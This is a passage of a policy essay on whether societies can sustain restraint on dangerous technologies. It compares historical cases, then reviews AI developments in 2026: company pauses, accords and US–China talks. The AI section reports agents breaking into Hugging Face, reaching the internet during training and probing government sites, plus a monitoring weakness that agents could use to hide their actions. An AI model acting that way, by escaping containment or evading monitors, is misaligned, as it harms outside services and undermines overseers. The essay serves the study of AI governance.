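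Barnett and his coauthors accept that governments have held back some technologies, but they consider these the easy cases. Countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job. Human cloning has been possible for only about one generation, and it would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage. They think the proper test is nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and which several countries built despite efforts to stop them. They also cite Britain's early ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and American controls on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Their conclusion is narrower than their title suggests, since they expect prevention to fail when a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, and they allow that delay or regulation may still be possible.

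Nuclear weapons do not fit even this version very well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, many others could have built them, and South Africa dismantled the six it had. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Mechanize that people have steered technology before and can develop some kinds ahead of others. It may also be enough for restraint to delay a technology. In the earlier pathogen example, delaying only the weapon by ten years roughly halved the chance of catastrophe.

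### Technologies that people turned down

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. This definition excludes anyone who avoids a technology only because it is useless or dangerous to them.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. Deliberately cooling the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented research on it. Safety rules raised the cost of building American nuclear plants about tenfold. During the Covid pandemic, deliberately infecting volunteers might have made vaccines available more than a month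 sooner, but researchers ran the first such trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

The nuclear case weakens Bostrom's argument that a neglected technology gets easier by itself. Reactors became cheaper with experience until about 1970. After that, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn, and costs rose. Restricting a technology's use can therefore slow its development and make it less tempting. But a taboo can disappear quickly. In 2006, the influential climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on cooling the planet, and within two years the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold.

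Korzekwa's main doubt about these cases is whether any one party could have captured the gains. A drug company would have kept little of the value of ending the pandemic a month earlier, and much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air for everyone. The cases show that societies will forgo enormous benefits, but they are weaker evidence that a company or government will give up an advantage over its rivals. They also show that restraint can hold when it is unwise. Korzekwa, for example, considers public support for the current nuclear safety rules a grave mistake.

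### Six attempts compared

Attempts to restrain dangerous research and weapons are closer to the present question. The table compares six of them.

| Case | What people restrained | Who could defect | How others could find out | What they gave up | How long it has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Certain experiments that join DNA from different organisms | Molecular biology laboratories | Publications, grant reviews, colleagues | Months of research | The pause lasted from 1974 to 1975, and later rules grew looser |
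| Biological Weapons Convention | Developing and stockpiling biological weapons | Any state with a drug industry | Spies and defectors, since the treaty has no inspectors | Weapons that most armies thought of little use | In force since 1975, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | A few dozen industrial states | Inspections, satellites | A powerful deterrent, which alliances partly replaced | In force since 1970, with four nuclear states outside it |
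| Montreal Protocol | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Chemical manufacturers | Air samples | Little, once substitutes existed | In force since 1989, with one large known violation |
| Heritable genome editing | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Any skilled team with access to a fertility clinic | Mostly the offender's own announcement | A treatment that few families need | One known breach, in 2018 |
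| Mirror life | Building a mirror bacterium | Nobody yet, later a few advanced laboratories | Publications, funding, purchases of unusual materials | Few benefits | Since December 2024, so far untested |

Scientists cite the pause in recombinant DNA research more often than any other case as a success. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, the following February and recommended resuming most of the work, with containment that matched the danger. The pause seems to have held, but everyone expected it to be short, and regulators relaxed the rules within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for waiting until containment is ready, but it gives little reason to think scientists would refuse an invention forever.

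The Biological Weapons Convention required its members to give up biological weapons permanently but provided no way to check that they had. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise. They learned the program's true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

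Restraint on heritable genome editing has a similar weakness. Scientists widely agreed that it was too early to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but in November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done so and that twin girls had been born. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. The punishment may have deterred imitators, but it came too late to prevent the births, and the world learned of them largely because he wanted credit. In 2025 American start-ups announced that they would also work toward pregnancies from edited embryos.

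Violations of the Montreal Protocol are much harder to hide, because air samples can reveal them without a confession or a defector. In 2018 scientists reported from such samples that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. They later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted.

### What the lasting cases share

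Restraint has lasted best where it required little sacrifice, which seems to have mattered even more than good detection. Most states kept the biological weapons treaty without inspections because they saw little military use for the weapons. Soviet leaders disagreed, and the lack of inspections let them violate the treaty for almost two decades. The Montreal Protocol deliberately made compliance less expensive by letting manufacturers sell substitutes and paying poorer countries to switch. Members also stopped trading the banned chemicals with outsiders, which made staying out expensive.

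Nuclear non-proliferation is the most encouraging case because it has restrained the spread of weapons that are so valuable to their owners. It has relied on inspectors, the difficulty of hiding the plants that make bomb material, and American promises to defend allies who did without their own weapons. But it has left existing arsenals in place, so it limits the number of owners far more than the danger from the weapons they already have.

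Whether restraint can hold also depends on how much failure people can tolerate. The ozone layer survived several years of illegal CFC production because the damage depends on the total amount released. Nine nuclear states are more dangerous than five, but probably much less dangerous than 50. A single escaped mirror bacterium might cause a catastrophe, so a ban on mirror life would have to succeed every time.

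None of these arrangements is yet 60 years old, so their record is weak evidence that restraint can last for centuries. Restraint with a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year has a 95 percent chance of lasting 50 years. With a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 61 percent chance, so 50 years without a failure are little help in telling the two rates apart. Over 500 years, the chance of lasting is 61 percent at the first rate and 0.7 percent at the second. For a 90 percent chance of lasting 500 years, the yearly chance of failure would have to be about one in 4,700.

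The yearly chance that restraint fails will not stay constant. A cheaper way to enrich uranium in a small building would make cheating easier, while better sensors would make it harder. Bostrom's conjecture suggests that cheaper methods will eventually be found for most technologies. An institution that has to last for centuries would therefore need to become stricter as cheating becomes easier, which increases the danger of permanent rule that Caplan and Hanson feared.

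### AI in 2026

AI has few of the features that helped earlier restraint last. Its developers expect to keep large profits, governments expect military advantages, and there is no substitute for it. In 2023, Korzekwa pointed out that a data center training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. He also warned that one powerful system might endanger the whole world, in which case rules as effective as those for nuclear power would not be enough.

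Competition has already weakened one promise of restraint. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from February 24, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, since a company that stops alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. For the same reason, no company can credibly promise to pause without some assurance about what the others will do. In July, employees of AI companies appealed for a slower pace in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

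OpenAI then paused training twice, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July and after an agent in training reached the internet in September. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later said it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold longer, until August 28. The company also estimated that its new monitoring requires about 20 percent as much computing as the activity being monitored, and acknowledged great cost and delays to its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at $4 million to $15 million. That is a small amount for a leading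 AI company, so the lost time was probably a larger sacrifice than the money.

OpenAI announced the second pause, which covered training of its latest models, on September 25 and resumed training on October 1. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems appeared. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company now trains its most capable models without internet access because its own agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected them to the outside. This restriction may matter more than the six-day delay.

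Outsiders still depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. The groups found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI has also argued that the law should require AI companies to report publicly how far their systems are improving themselves. Such reports would help rivals and governments judge whether a company was racing ahead, provided someone could check them.

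### Appeals and agreements

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to put independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk also endorsed it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary. Independent evaluation, the only proposal the two companies adopted, doesn't slow any company down, although it could make a later agreement easier to verify.

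On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Trump presented it as a way for companies to police themselves. A few days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China, as quoted by Condon. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on November 19, he went further and rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI, but also said that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

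He has nevertheless agreed to discuss those dangers with China. In September he and President Xi Jinping set up what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would have a direct channel for reporting serious incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

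After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The wording quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it limits the use of AI, not its development, and no public account explains how either country would know if the other broke it. A commander who approved hundreds of an AI's recommendations without examining any of them would still appear to an outside observer to be in charge.

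The rivalry continued during these talks. Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American chip controls among the threats to better relations. Restricting a rival's chips may slow its AI development, but it gives the rival a reason to distrust proposals for shared limits.

### Two ways to read the year

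The hopeful reading is that restraint became normal surprisingly quickly. One of the leading developers twice stopped valuable work though no law required it, disclosed why, and accepted higher costs afterwards. Its main rival called for a slower pace, and the two most powerful governments opened a channel for reporting accidents. Early arms control also began with limited steps. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles.

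On the other reading, competition limited restraint throughout. Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on its lead, OpenAI resumed within weeks or days, and the American government refused to slow down because it was ahead. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI writes that "the point is not to stop progress". The pauses resemble Asilomar, where researchers stopped until they had better containment. The companies' pauses were useful as safety measures, but too short and limited to show whether a company would accept a lasting disadvantage.

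The evidence for the second reading is stronger so far. Suppose five companies agree to hold back, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of breaking the agreement. The chance that all five comply for ten years is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8 percent. If reliable inspections cut each company's yearly chance of breaking the agreement to 0.5 percent, the chance that all five comply rises to about 78 percent. But one company's defection would make the others more likely to follow, and nobody has yet built inspections of that quality. The same calculation shows why evaluators inside the companies could matter a great deal, even if they cannot order anyone to stop.

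Korzekwa expected the nuclear experience to be more useful if powerful AI needed large facilities and easily tracked equipment. Today's most advanced training does need huge data centers, which would give inspectors an advantage for now. But better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If that requirement fell by a factor of three each year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years. An agreement that relied on counting chips could then delay a dangerous system for several years, but it would need another way to find violators long before the end of the century.
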